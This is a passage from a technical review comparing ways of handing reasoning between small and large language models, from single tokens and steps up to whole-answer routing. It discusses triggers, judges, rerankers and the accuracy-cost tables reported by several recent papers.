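| Large model alone | 60.0 | 220 | 52.7 | 249 |

Of the mixed methods, GlimpRouter was the most accurate and the second fastest, behind choosing steps at random. But random choice came within about four points of its accuracy on AIME, which is little more than one problem, and within 1.5 points on programming. Most of the improvement over the small model came from having the large model write some of the steps, regardless of which ones.

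On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B alone scored 61.1 percent in 76 seconds and Qwen3-32B alone scored 61.9 percent in 194 seconds, so a judge could gain little accuracy by handing steps to the larger model. On the 2025 AIME, GlimpRouter scored 51.7 percent in 163 seconds with the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as its large model. That large model alone scored 46.7 percent in 220 seconds, and the small model alone scored 45.0 percent. The small model's strength probably also explains why SpecReason lost no accuracy here, after losing 30 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter drafter.

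### Handing over on certain words

Reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively" when they stop to reconsider. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Thinking*, found that these words usually follow a blank line, and that small models use them more in wrong answers than in right ones. Their method needs no training and no access to probabilities. After each blank line the small model writes a sentence, and the software searches it for words from a list:

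- If the sentence expresses doubt or agreement, the large model writes the next short passage, about 20 tokens.
- If it announces a check, as "verify" does, the large model carries out the check.
- If the trace has already expressed doubt too many times, the software inserts a sentence proposing to look for wrong steps, and the large model continues from there.

With the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, the pair scored 89.4 percent on MATH-500, compared with 83.2 for the small model alone and 92.8 for the large one. The large model wrote 19 percent of the tokens, and the average trace shrank from 5,439 tokens to 4,583. Yang and colleagues calculated from operation counts, rather than timing it, that the pair produces three times as many tokens per second as the large model.

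Only one of TrigReason's three triggers depends on wording. The large model writes the opening steps, because small models tend to start calculating before they have a plan. Later, if several steps in a row contain words of hesitation, the large model writes the next few.

The remaining trigger, the opposite of the entropy rule, fires when the small model is overconfident, giving nearly all the tokens in a step a very high probability. In their analysis, Zhao and colleagues counted a step as overconfident if more than 85 percent of its tokens had a perplexity below 1.05, which means a probability above about 0.95. They examined 160 small-model traces on 10 problems where the large model did much better. In the 93 traces with a clear mistake, 95 percent of the faulty steps were overconfident, compared with 38 percent of all steps.

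This can be true even though entropy was found to be higher before harmful tokens, because calculation errors often occur on tokens the model predicts with near certainty. The trigger may work largely by detecting calculation. It is also imprecise. If one step in 20 is faulty, a rule that flags 95 percent of the faulty steps and 38 percent of all steps makes about seven needless handoffs for every useful one.

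Zhao and colleagues report that TrigReason is about as accurate as the large model alone on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. When the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was paired with QwQ-32B on the 2024 AIME, the small model wrote 61 percent of the tokens, compared with 36 percent under SpecReason. In the setup with a paid online model, TrigReason took 44 percent less time than SpecReason and cost 73 percent less. Compared with the large model alone, that works out to roughly 31 percent less time and 62 percent less money.

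### Letting the large model lead

In RelayGen, the large model does most of the reasoning and hands easy stretches to the small one. RelayGen measures difficulty by the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens, and treats a stretch as easy when the margin is wide.

Song and colleagues had the large model write 160 solutions to competition problems. For each word on a list of connectives and similar cues, they averaged the margin over the rest of the sentence. They chose as switch cues the words followed by clearly wider margins than usual. These words would have been hard to guess, since "thus" tended to introduce easy text and "so" often did not. When the large model writes a switch cue, the small model finishes the sentence and hands back control.

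The small model also writes the final reply once the reasoning is over. To test whether it can, Song and colleagues gave 728 reasoning traces by Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-0.6B, which only had to write the reply. Its answer matched the large model's in 727 cases.

RelayGen was compared with two methods in which the small model leads, using Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B with a limit of about 32,800 tokens. Accuracy was measured on all 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, with four answers per problem, while speed and the large model's share were measured on only five of the problems.

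| Method | AIME 2025, % correct | Large-model share, % | Speed relative to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 31.7 | 0 | |
| Speculative Thinking | 40.8 | 25.5 | 2.21 |
| R2R | 62.5 | 19.3 | 1.30 |
| RelayGen | 68.3 | 69.8 | 1.29 |
| Large model alone | 70.0 | 100 | 1.00 |

Speculative Thinking closed about a quarter of the gap between the two models, and R2R closed four-fifths of it with fewer large-model tokens. Words of doubt are apparently a poor guide to where a small model needs help on hard problems. R2R was trained to find the tokens that matter, but that precision makes it slower.

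RelayGen's accuracy stayed within two points of the large model's, the equivalent of two answers out of 120. Its errors are also less harmful than those of a scheme that starts with the small model. If RelayGen misses an easy stretch, the large model writes a few sentences that the small one could have written, whereas missing a hard stretch in the other scheme produces a wrong step. The choice of cue words still matters, because accuracy fell to 60.0 percent when every word on the list triggered a switch.

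Because of this caution, the large model writes 70 percent of the text. To gain more speed, Song and colleagues added speculative decoding with Eagle-3 whenever the large model was writing. The combination ran 2.20 times as fast as the large model alone, compared with 1.79 times for Eagle-3 without RelayGen. Speculative decoding needs long uninterrupted stretches by the large model, which R2R's single-token handoffs don't provide.

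### A trained policy

The methods so far apply the same test to every step. The best choice may also depend on what has happened and what is still to come. An uncertain step near the end of a sound argument may need no help, while the same uncertainty at the start could justify calling the large model. Si, Lee and Bastani (2026), in *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning*, therefore treat routing as a constrained sequential decision problem. They seek the policy with the lowest expected cost that satisfies

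P(the pair is right, or the large model is wrong) ≥ 1 − α

With α set to 0.02, the pair may fail on at most 2 questions in 100 that the large model would have answered correctly. Questions that the large model would also get wrong do not count toward this limit.

The policy is a tiny network with three layers of 64 units. At each step it receives the small model's confidence on the mathematical tokens, the step's number and length, and whether the step gives the final answer. It may also receive an estimate of the problem's difficulty. The policy then either continues with the small model or escalates to the large one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network together with the threshold above which it escalates.

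Checking the constraint exactly would require following every possible sequence of choices. During training, Si and colleagues also count a trace as acceptable if GPT-4o-mini finds no fault in any of its steps. This makes training practical, but the guarantee then depends on another judge that can make mistakes.

They tested the policy with Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Computation is measured in trillions of operations per question. OmniMath is a set of Olympiad-level problems. STEER is an earlier method that applies a threshold to the small model's confidence.

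| System | MATH-500, % correct | Computation | OmniMath, % correct | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 73.0 | 1.82 | 26.4 | 2.72 |
| SpecReason | 77.4 | 7.74 | 28.0 | 12.8 |
| STEER | 79.6 | 6.38 | 28.3 | 9.16 |
| RSD | 79.8 | 4.56 | 30.0 | 8.54 |
| Trained policy | 82.8 | 5.34 | 29.1 | 8.24 |
| Large model alone | 79.6 | 9.10 | 28.2 | 13.56 |

The policy beat the large model on both benchmarks with about 60 percent of the computation. The saving in computation is a firmer result than the 3.2-point lead on MATH-500. The same 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.2 percent on that benchmark in the RSD experiments of Liao and colleagues, so changing the prompt and sampling settings moves the score as much as the policy does. RSD did about as well as the policy, but it needs a reward model that suits the task.

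The results were weaker with GPT-4.1-mini as the large model. The policy matched the large model's accuracy on MATH-500 for 38 percent of the price, but on OmniMath it was 4.4 points less accurate and only 15 percent cheaper. RSD was more accurate than the policy on both benchmarks, and cheaper on MATH-500. Si and colleagues suspect that their confidence signal was worse because the commercial interface provides only limited probabilities.

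### When to trust a drafted step

*Vanguard* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for trusting drafts, one for accuracy and one for speed. The accuracy condition is that the judge's probabilities are calibrated, so that 80 percent of the steps it rates as 80 percent likely to be right are right. If the system keeps only steps with a probability of at least τ, then on average at most a fraction 1 − τ of the accepted steps are wrong. If the judge's probabilities are off by up to ε, the bound becomes 1 − τ + ε. With calibration, a threshold keeps its meaning on new tasks, unlike SpecReason's grades.

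The second condition is that accepted drafts save more time than drafting and judging take:

time to draft + time to judge < share of drafts accepted × time for a large-model step

Suppose the large model takes 10 seconds for a step, drafting takes 3 seconds and judging takes 1. The system then saves time only if it accepts more than 40 percent of the drafts.

*Vanguard* tests these ideas on agents that operate websites and phones from screenshots. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model drafts four candidates for each step. A separate commercial model, Jev, uses the screenshot to assign each candidate a probability of being right. The agent uses the most probable candidate if its probability is at least 0.5. Otherwise, an 8-billion-parameter model writes the step.

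On Mind2Web, a test of web tasks, the small model alone got 42.4 percent of steps right and the large model alone got 64.4 percent. Together they got 66.5 percent, with the large model writing 26 percent of the steps. On websites that were not in the data used to choose the threshold, the pair scored 66.8 percent and the large model alone 63.3 percent. When the large model was the judge and answered the same question about the same candidates, the pair scored 65.5 percent on the first test and 65.1 percent on the new websites. The large model's probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold hardly changed which candidates it accepted.

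The information given to the judge mattered as much as its calibration. When the judge was not given the screenshot, the two models together did no better than the large model alone. A judge that reads only the text cannot detect when a fluent step clicks on a button that isn't there.

The pair can beat the large model only if the drafts contain correct steps that the large model would miss. Across 16 combinations of models and tasks, Mao and colleagues compared how often at least one of the four candidates was correct with how often the large model was. The difference between the two rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the pair's gain. A developer can therefore measure this difference before building a judge, to estimate whether one would help.

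These agent tests are easier than long mathematical reasoning in one respect, because Mao and colleagues scored each Mind2Web step with the correct history before it, so a mistake in one step could not affect the next. Solutions to MATH-500 problems averaged 18 steps in the RSD experiments. If each accepted step has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all 18 will be correct only about 40 percent of the time. A long trace therefore needs a much stricter threshold for accepting steps, or a model that can find and correct earlier mistakes.

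Judging finished steps also delays corrections. If the small model writes a wrong sign in the third token of a 60-token step, it writes another 57 tokens before the judge checks the step. If the judge rejects it, the large model rewrites all 60 tokens, including those the small model could have written correctly, whereas R2R would ideally replace only one. GlimpRouter avoids the wasted draft by deciding at the start of the step, so it can't catch mistakes that come later. If the small model predicts with high confidence that a step begins with "So" and then writes 17 × 6 = 104, GlimpRouter lets the error through, while a judge that reads the finished step can check the product.

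## Whether the receiving model can use what it is given

A handoff at the right moment can still fail if the next model cannot build on the text it receives. For example, the large model may skip an intermediate step that the small model needs to continue. *FutureBridge* therefore argues that the token the large model prefers is not always the one that helps the small model most. The large model faces a similar problem when it takes over a trace that already contains a mistake.

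### Choosing among the small model's own candidates

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Select to Think*, tested how little the large model needs to contribute. In their method, S2T, the small model proposes eight candidates for the next token, and the large model only picks the one it considers most probable. It does this at the 1 percent of positions where the two models' distributions differ most. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

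D = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p is the large model's distribution, q the small model's, and the sum runs over all tokens v. D is high when the large model strongly favors a token that the small model thinks unlikely.

At these positions, the small model usually ranks the large model's preferred token near the top, but often not first. Using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, Ye and colleagues found that the two models' first choices matched at only a third of these positions on MATH-500, but the large model's choice was among the small model's top eight 96 percent of the time. With a small model of 0.5 billion parameters, the latter figure was still at least 83 percent.

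Limiting the large model to the small model's candidate tokens did not reduce accuracy. Over four mathematics benchmarks, S2T, which applies this limit, averaged 55.8 percent, compared with 55.7 percent when the large model could write any token at the same positions. The small model alone averaged 36.9 percent.

But S2T does not save time. It took 40.5 seconds per MATH-500 problem, compared with 31.9 for the large model alone. Measuring the divergence requires the large model's probabilities at every token, and S2T took almost exactly as long as running both models throughout would. The large model's choices are more useful as training data. In a variant called S2T-Local, the small model learns from them to rank its own candidates, then runs without the large model. S2T-Local averaged 45.8 percent, keeping about half of S2T's gain, and took 10.2 seconds per MATH-500 problem.

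Ye and colleagues also varied the trigger but always used the large model at 1 percent of positions. The small model alone scored 54.4 percent on MATH-500.

| Trigger | Both models' first choices match, % | Large model's choice in small model's top eight, % | MATH-500, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 32.9 | 96.3 | 81.1 |
| Small model's entropy | 40.0 | 95.8 | 56.5 |
| Random | 93.4 | 100 | 55.5 |

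Random positions are nearly useless because the models already agree at most of them. (A second test of the random trigger gave 64.0 percent, so the results are quite noisy.) More surprisingly, choosing a better-ranked token at high-entropy positions hardly helped, even though one was nearly always available and the models disagreed at 60 percent of these positions. Many of these disagreements were probably harmless, such as "so" versus "thus", while the small model's confident mistakes went uncorrected. The entropy trigger reached 78.5 percent when it was applied to 20 percent of positions instead of 1 percent.

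### Choosing a token the small model can follow

S2T assumes that the large model's favorite among the candidates is also the best one for the small model to continue from. *FutureBridge* instead trains a reranker, a lightweight addition to the small model, to choose tokens that the small model can build on. Training has five steps:

1. The small model works through problems from the MATH training set, and the system records points where its entropy is unusually high.
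2. From each point, the large model writes a complete solution. The system keeps the point only if the final answer is correct.
3. Both models supply their eight most probable next tokens. Without duplicates, the pool averages about 13 candidates.
4. The small model reads each candidate followed by the same 64 tokens of the large model's solution, and calculates how probable it finds those 64 tokens.
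5. The reranker learns to predict the resulting scores from the trace and the candidate alone.

If f₁ to f_H are the tokens of the fixed continuation and q is the small model's distribution, the score of a candidate c is

B(c) = (1/H) · Σ log q(f_h | trace, c, f₁ … f_{h−1})

Suppose the continuation has two tokens. The small model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 after one candidate, and 0.2 and 0.4 after another. The scores are −0.46 and −1.26, so the first candidate ranks higher.

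At inference time, when entropy is high, the large model supplies its eight candidates. The reranker picks one token from the joint pool without seeing a continuation, and the small model resumes from there.

The score favors the large model's route, because the continuation originally followed the large model's token. If the large model wrote "Factor the quadratic", the candidate "Complete" is scored on how well "Complete the quadratic" reads, although completing the square might also solve the problem. To check the scores, *FutureBridge* had the small model finish its answer from each candidate. The reranker put pairs of candidates in the right order 68.3 percent of the time, against 61.2 percent for the large model's probabilities and 56.9 percent for the small model's.

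These tests also revealed how often a single token is enough. On MATH-500, the small model's top eight contained a token from which it went on to a correct answer at 49.6 percent of the points tested. For the joint pool, the figure was 63.4 percent. This is a stricter test than that of Ye and colleagues, who counted whether the large model's preferred token was available, not whether the small model could succeed with it. At over a third of the points, no candidate in either model's top eight led the small model to the right answer. (*FutureBridge* also reports that the reranker's choice succeeded at 74.4 percent of points on MATH-500. That is impossible if only 63.4 percent of the pools contain a successful token, so the two figures must rest on different sets of points or different definitions.)

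The main comparison paired Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B and limited each answer to 4,096 tokens. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and all pairs used the same entropy trigger.

| Candidates from | Ranked by | Average, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone, no handoffs | | 37.30 |
| Both models | Reranker | 50.38 |
| Both models | Large model's probability | 47.2 |
| Small model | Reranker | 47.9 |
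| Small model | Large model's probability (S2T) | 49.14 |
| Large model | Reranker | 48.3 |

Ranking the joint pool by the large model's probability always selects that model's most probable token, so this row is equivalent to an ordinary one-token handoff. The reranker scored 3.2 points higher with the same candidates, which is good evidence that the large model's most probable token is not always the most useful one.

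But when the candidates came only from the small model, the large model's probability did better than the reranker by 1.2 points. Perhaps the small model's shortlist already excludes most tokens it could not use, so picking tokens by the large model's probability does little harm. That would also explain why S2T beat the ordinary one-token handoff. The full system's advantage over S2T was only 1.24 points, but it grew to 7.16 when Qwen3-0.6B was the small model. A weaker model may well depend more on receiving a token it can follow.

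*FutureBridge* then trained the reranker on progressively worse continuations:

| Continuation used in training | Average, % correct |
|---|---|
| Leads to a correct answer | 50.38 |
| Answer not checked | 48.2 |
| Leads to a wrong answer | 46.1 |
| Taken from a different point | 44.3 |
| Tokens shuffled | 43.2 |

The steady decline suggests that the reranker uses information from the content of the continuation. But with shuffled tokens, the pair still scored 5.9 points more than the small model alone, nearly half of the full gain. A control that picked tokens from the pool at random would show how much of this 5.9-point gain depends on ranking.

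The two papers report conflicting results for entropy as a trigger. In the *FutureBridge* tests, S2T with an entropy trigger raised the MATH-500 score from 64.0 to 79.7 percent, with an average of 4.8 calls per problem across the benchmarks. Ye and colleagues found almost no gain from entropy at a similar rate. The small models differ, but neither paper explains so large a gap.

### Consulting the large model at random

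*MENTORCOLLAB* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) consults the large model at random, with a probability of 25 percent at each word boundary, rather than predicting when the small model needs help. If both models would write the same word, the small model continues. If not, each writes 16 tokens, and a verifier chooses which version to keep. The verifier is either the small model, which answers a short question about the two unlabeled versions, or a small trained network that reads the small model's internal state.

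Wang and colleagues tested five small models with three large ones on mathematics, general knowledge and commonsense reasoning. Averaged over the large models, accuracy rose in 12 of the 15 combinations of small model and subject, and the mean gain was 3.0 points. However, the limit of 512 tokens per answer was too low for the large models. Qwen3-32B scored only 3.2 percent on MATH because it rarely finished its answers.

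Wang and colleagues therefore repeated some of the tests with higher limits. They also ran Nudging, which hands over when the small model's top-token probability falls below 0.40. These are the MATH scores for Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B:

| Output limit, tokens | Small model | Large model | Nudging | MentorCollab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 40.0 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 45.0 |
| 1,024 | 43.4 | 26.8 | 33.8 | 51.8 |
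| 2,048 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

With a 512-token limit, Nudging made the small model far worse, apparently because the pair adopted the large model's wordy style and ran out of tokens. Correct help can therefore still be unsuitable. Most of MentorCollab's advantage disappeared when the limit was raised enough for the large model to finish more often. With Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B at 2,048 tokens, Nudging scored 56.2 percent, MentorCollab 45.4 percent and the small model alone 44.2 percent.

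The moment of a handoff can matter even though MentorCollab succeeds with random consultation. The system selects where to use the large model's text after consulting it instead of before. It checks a quarter of the word boundaries, ignores those where the models agree and lets the verifier reject the large model's text at the rest. With Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B, the verifier had to choose at only about 5 percent of positions. In S2T, a random trigger at 1 percent of positions gives only about five chances per answer, and the models agree at nearly all of them. Random consultation can work if it is frequent and a good comparison follows, but it takes many calls to the large model to find the places where help is useful.

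How much the verifier helps also depends on the small model. Qwen3-8B-Base lost accuracy without the verifier when consultations were frequent. For the weaker Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, the verifier sometimes rejected useful help, and accepting all help could work better.

### Continuing a stronger model's reasoning

A small model may find it easy to use a few tokens of help, but some schemes give it a long stretch of reasoning to continue. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off solutions to 5,000 MATH problems at three points and had a smaller model finish them. They made the cuts at 25, 50 and 75 percent of each solution's cumulative log-probability, so each part contained a set share of the first model's uncertainty rather than of its tokens.

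| First model (score alone) | Second model (score alone) | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (68.1) | Gemma 3 1B (36.3) | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B (68.1) | Llama 3.1 8B (47.8) | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (60.8) | Llama 3.1 8B (47.8) | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (60.8) | Gemma 3 1B (36.3) | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that handoffs work better within a model family. They point to Gemma 3 1B, which scored 36.2 percent when it continued the early part of a Llama solution, far below the 60.8 percent of the model that started it. But Gemma 3 1B scores 36.3 percent alone, so continuing the Llama text barely changed its score. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower than it does alone when it continued the first quarter or half of a solution by a larger model in the same family.

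The change in accuracy from each second model's own score depends more on which model started the solution than on whether the two models are from the same family. With 75 percent cuts, Gemma 3 4B's solutions raised accuracy by 19 points within its family and 16 points outside it. Llama 3.1 70B's solutions raised it by 2 points within its family and 6 points outside it. The prompt may explain some of the losses, since it put the partial solution after the question in the user's message instead of at the start of the second model's answer.

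A small model may also be unable to finish a hard problem even from a good start. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested ten models on mathematics problems that each had solved at most once in eight attempts, giving them the first 20 to 80 percent of a stronger model's reasoning. On the problems that were this hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2 percent. However, Li and Goyal chose the problems for their difficulty, and the stronger model helped only at the beginning, whereas in R2R the large model can help again whenever the two diverge.

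How much the text helps also depends on whether the receiver can keep reasoning before it answers. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that partial traces often helped models that could continue reasoning. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on AIME stayed low until they had most of the trace.

### Inheriting a flawed trace

Several experiments with single models suggest that continuing from mistaken reasoning can seriously reduce a model's accuracy. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), a model's accuracy fell from 50.3 to 38.3 percent when it continued from the first 30 percent of a misleading trace. A correct start of the same length raised it to 70.3 percent. Training the model to continue from failed traces reduced the loss from 12 points to 6.5, but it also reduced the benefit of a correct start from 20 points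 to 12.

Showing a model a flawed reasoning trace can make it more likely to repeat the mistake than showing it only the question. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) asked a model to repair wrong arithmetic solutions from another model in the same family. The repairing model repeated the original wrong answer 74.3 percent of the time when it saw the full trace and 12.8 percent when it saw only the question. Cutting the trace back to a part that had passed a reliability check lowered the 74.3 percent figure to 31.8 percent. On GSM8K, however, cutting traces did slightly worse than a rule applied to each trace as a whole.

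A large model that takes over late may therefore be unable to recover. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed AIME traces by Qwen3-4B at ten points and had the same model continue 16 times from each. In the examples it plots, the model often reached the right answer from early cuts, but past some point in the trace its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. A stronger model would presumably recover more often, but it would still do better if the system first deleted the text after the mistake, as the rollback in Big Little Decoder does.

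But a model that is better at solving problems is not necessarily better at recovering when its reasoning is disrupted. Li and Goyal interrupted correct reasoning from 15 models by inserting a passage from the same model's work on a different question. On mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models still reached the right answer 74.9 percent of the time on average. Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4 percent of the time, Qwen3-32B 71.8 percent, and AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at solving mathematics problems alone, 33.4 percent. Recovering from an irrelevant passage is different from correcting a plausible wrong step, so these figures don't predict how well a large model would correct a small one. They do suggest testing a large model's ability to recover before choosing it for handoffs.

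Interruptions did the most damage at the start, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original reasoning, 13 of the 15 models recovered at least 83.5 percent of the time. A handoff system could therefore make sure the trace restates the question before the large model takes over.

Sometimes the system cannot delete a mistake because the user has already read it. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, designed a model of about 28 million parameters for devices such as smartwatches. It immediately displays the first four to eight words of a chat reply, and a large model on a remote server writes the rest. By default, a chat model would respond to these words as if they were a complete message, so the prompt tells it to continue them in mid-sentence. If the opening is wrong, the large model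 recovers in one of three ways:

- Explicit correction: it writes "Correction:" and a sentence that puts the mistake right.
- Natural recovery: it moves to the right answer with a bridging sentence of at most 12 words.
- Humor: it treats the mistake as a deliberate joke or detour.

Even in ordinary conversation, the large model has more to correct when the small model writes more before the handover. Qwen3-235B had to correct 3.7 percent of four-word openings, 8.4 percent of eight-word openings and 16.4 percent of sixteen-word openings. In a study with 15 participants, natural recovery was the most popular and explicit correction the least. Explicit correction is probably better than natural recovery for a reasoning trace, because the trace must show the next model clearly which statement no longer holds.

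### Different tokenizers

Token-level handoffs are also harder between models from different families, which usually split text into tokens differently. One model might treat "102" as a single token while another splits it into "1", "0" and "2", so their next-token probabilities refer to different units. A rule that compares p(v) with q(v) needs the token v in both vocabularies, and so does a shared pool of candidates. *FutureBridge* therefore requires both models to use the same tokenizer. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues could test Co-LLM on only three of their model pairs.

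Converting the trace to the other model's tokens does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the small model has written "10" and is about to add "2" when the large model takes over. If the large model's tokenizer has a token for "102", the large model would nearly always have seen that token in training rather than "10" followed by "2". It may therefore give "2" too low a probability and leave the number as 10, even if it would have written 102 itself.

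Switching between words avoids most such cases, which is why MentorCollab compares the models at word boundaries. Handing over whole steps is safer still, since a step rarely ends in the middle of a word or number. The smartwatch model of Cheng and colleagues has a vocabulary of 12,288 tokens, less than a tenth the size of Qwen's, but the large model can continue its replies because they arrive as whole words.

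## Handing over the whole answer, and how the levels compare

In whole-answer routing, a router picks a model based on the question, and that model writes the entire response. Neither model reads the other's text, which avoids the difficulties of continuing another model's trace. The two models can use different tokenizers and come from different companies, and neither has to reveal its probabilities. Standard serving software can run the scheme without modification because no answer switches models partway through. In their work on TokenRouter, Fu and colleagues name ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor as products that route whole queries.

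The drawback is that the router must judge a question before any reasoning exists. Lyu and colleagues point out that a question can look easy and turn hard halfway through. By then the choice of model is fixed. A hard question also contains many easy steps, and the large model writes all of them.

### Predicting the better model

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers to estimate the probability that the large model would give a better answer than the small one. If the estimate is at least α, the router sends the question to the large model. Raising α keeps more questions with the small model.

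The training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. After filtering, Ong and colleagues had 65,000 votes on 64 models. Any particular pair of models had met in fewer than 0.1 percent of the comparisons, too few to learn from. They therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by rating, and treated the top two tiers as large models and the third as small ones. They tried four kinds of router:

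- Similarity-weighted ranking gives past votes more weight if their questions resemble the new one, and calculates the two models' relative strength from the weighted votes.
- Matrix factorization learns a vector for each model and scores how well it fits the question.
- A classifier based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, reads the question and outputs the probability.
- A classifier based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 does the same.

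The main tests paired GPT-4 with Mixtral 8x7B, a cheaper open-weight model. On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, the best router closed half the gap between the models by sending GPT-4 13 percent of the questions, compared with 49 percent for random routing. On GSM8K, the best router needed 34 percent and random routing 50 percent.

Even the GSM8K result depended on extra training data, about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. The routers trained only on the website's votes needed 54 to 59 percent on GSM8K, slightly worse than random routing. Ong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of similar questions among the votes. A router for mathematics therefore seems to need training on similar data. Changing the models caused less trouble. Without retraining, the same routers beat random routing on MT Bench for two other pairs: Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1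 70B with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Escalating after a finished answer

In a cascade, the small model finishes its answer, and then a scoring rule estimates whether that answer is reliable. If it seems unreliable, the large model answers the question from the beginning. Ong and colleagues describe two examples. FrugalGPT queries one model after another until it gets a reliable answer, and AutoMix has the small model check its own answer first.

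The scoring rule can check a complete answer for mistakes, so it has more information than a router. The large model starts from the question alone, which keeps it from being misled by errors in the small model's trace but also means it can't use the sound part. The system spends compute on two answers whenever it escalates. This is a particular problem in long reasoning, where a failing small model may write until it reaches the output limit, as the one in the R2R tests probably often did.

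### The limits of choosing by question

A simple calculation shows what any whole-answer router has to beat. Let s be the small model's accuracy, l the large model's, and f the fraction of questions that go to the large model. If the router chooses at random, the expected accuracy is

s + f · (l − s)

A skilled router does better by choosing questions that only the large model can answer. But it can change the result only on the questions it sends, so the system's accuracy can't exceed s + f, the small model's accuracy plus the fraction of questions sent. If the small model answers 40 percent correctly and the router sends 5 percent, the system can't score above 45 percent.

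Token handoffs can exceed this limit because a small share of tokens can be spread over nearly all the questions. RelayLLM, for example, raised its small model's score from 42.5 to 49.5 percent while the large model wrote only 1.07 percent of the tokens. Huang and colleagues report a 6.9-point advantage over a random router with the same share, which would score 42.6 percent. If the two models write answers of similar length, handing over whole questions at that share would reach only about 43.6 percent, even with a perfect choice of questions.

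This random router uses the small model as it was before training, which makes RelayLLM look better by comparison. With the GRPO-trained small model, which scored 44.1 percent, RelayLLM's advantage over random routing falls from 6.9 to 5.4 points, and the ceiling rises to 45.1 percent, still more than four points below RelayLLM. To match RelayLLM, a random router would have to send about 60 percent of the questions to the large model if it used the untrained small model, or 54 percent if it used the trained one.

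Huang and colleagues also plot a "perfect" router, which sends the large model every question the small one can't solve. It scores at least as high as the large model, but it sends 57.5 percent of the questions, including those that neither model can answer. A router that could also predict the large model's failures would match the large model's accuracy while sending only 11.6 percent of them.

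A takeover has the same ceiling as whole-answer routing, since it can change the result only on questions where it happens. PyroDash's effect on accuracy is closer to that of whole-answer routing than to that of R2R or RelayLLM, although Lyu and colleagues describe it as token-level because the small model can hand over at any token.

### Accuracy at different large-model shares

The table shows four sets of tests, each of which includes more than one level of handoff. Each score is an average over the benchmarks in its set. Scores are comparable only within a set, because the models, benchmarks and output limits differ between sets.

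| Tests | System | What the large model writes | Large-model share, % | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R: DeepSeek 1.5B and 32B; 32,000 tokens; mathematics, science and programming | Small model alone | Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| | Four RouteLLM routers | Whole answers | About 41 | 29–31 |
| | R2R | Single tokens | 12.9 | 46 |
| | Large model alone | Everything | 100 | 50 |
| RelayLLM: Qwen3 1.7B and 8B; six mathematics benchmarks | Small model alone | Nothing | 0 | 42.5 |
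| | Random router (calculated) | Whole answers | 1.07 | 42.6 |
| | RelayLLM | Passages of a requested length | 1.07 | 49.5 |
| | Large model alone | Everything | 100 | 54.1 |
| PyroDash: Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-5.2; 8,192 tokens per model; five mathematics benchmarks | Small model alone | Nothing | 0 | 28.36 |
| | RouteLLM | Whole answers | 77.4 | 52.74 |
| | GlimpRouter | Steps | 75.1 | 54.20 |
| | PyroDash, λ = 0.6 | The rest of the answer | 1.9 | 54.55 |
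| | PyroDash, λ = 0.05 | The rest of the answer | 95.3 | 64.04 |
| | Large model alone | Everything | 100 | 57.68 |
| FutureBridge: Qwen3 1.7B and 32B; 4,096 tokens; five mathematics benchmarks | Small model alone | Nothing | 0 | 37.30 |
| | R2R | At most eight single tokens | Under 1 | 47.70 |
| | Takeover | The rest of the answer | Not reported | 48.40 |
| | FutureBridge | Candidates for about five tokens | Under 1 | 50.38 |
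| | Large model alone | Everything | 100 | Not reported |

### Whole-answer routers that do no better than chance

Fu and colleagues' R2R tests show the widest gap between levels. R2R scored 46 percent with an average of 5.6 billion active parameters per token, while the whole-answer routers scored 29 to 31 percent with about 14 billion. At that average, the large model wrote about 41 percent of the tokens, since (14 − 1.5) / (32 − 1.5) = 0.41.

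But these routers seem to have done no better than random routing. The small model wrote about 28,000 tokens per answer and the large one about 17,000, so when the large model wrote 41 percent of the tokens, it answered roughly 54 percent of the questions. Sending that many questions to it at random would score about 31 percent, as much as the best of the four routers. At an average of about 7 billion parameters, random routing would score about 21 percent, and the routers scored 20 or 21. More suitable training might have helped, since routers trained on chat votes did badly on GSM8K.

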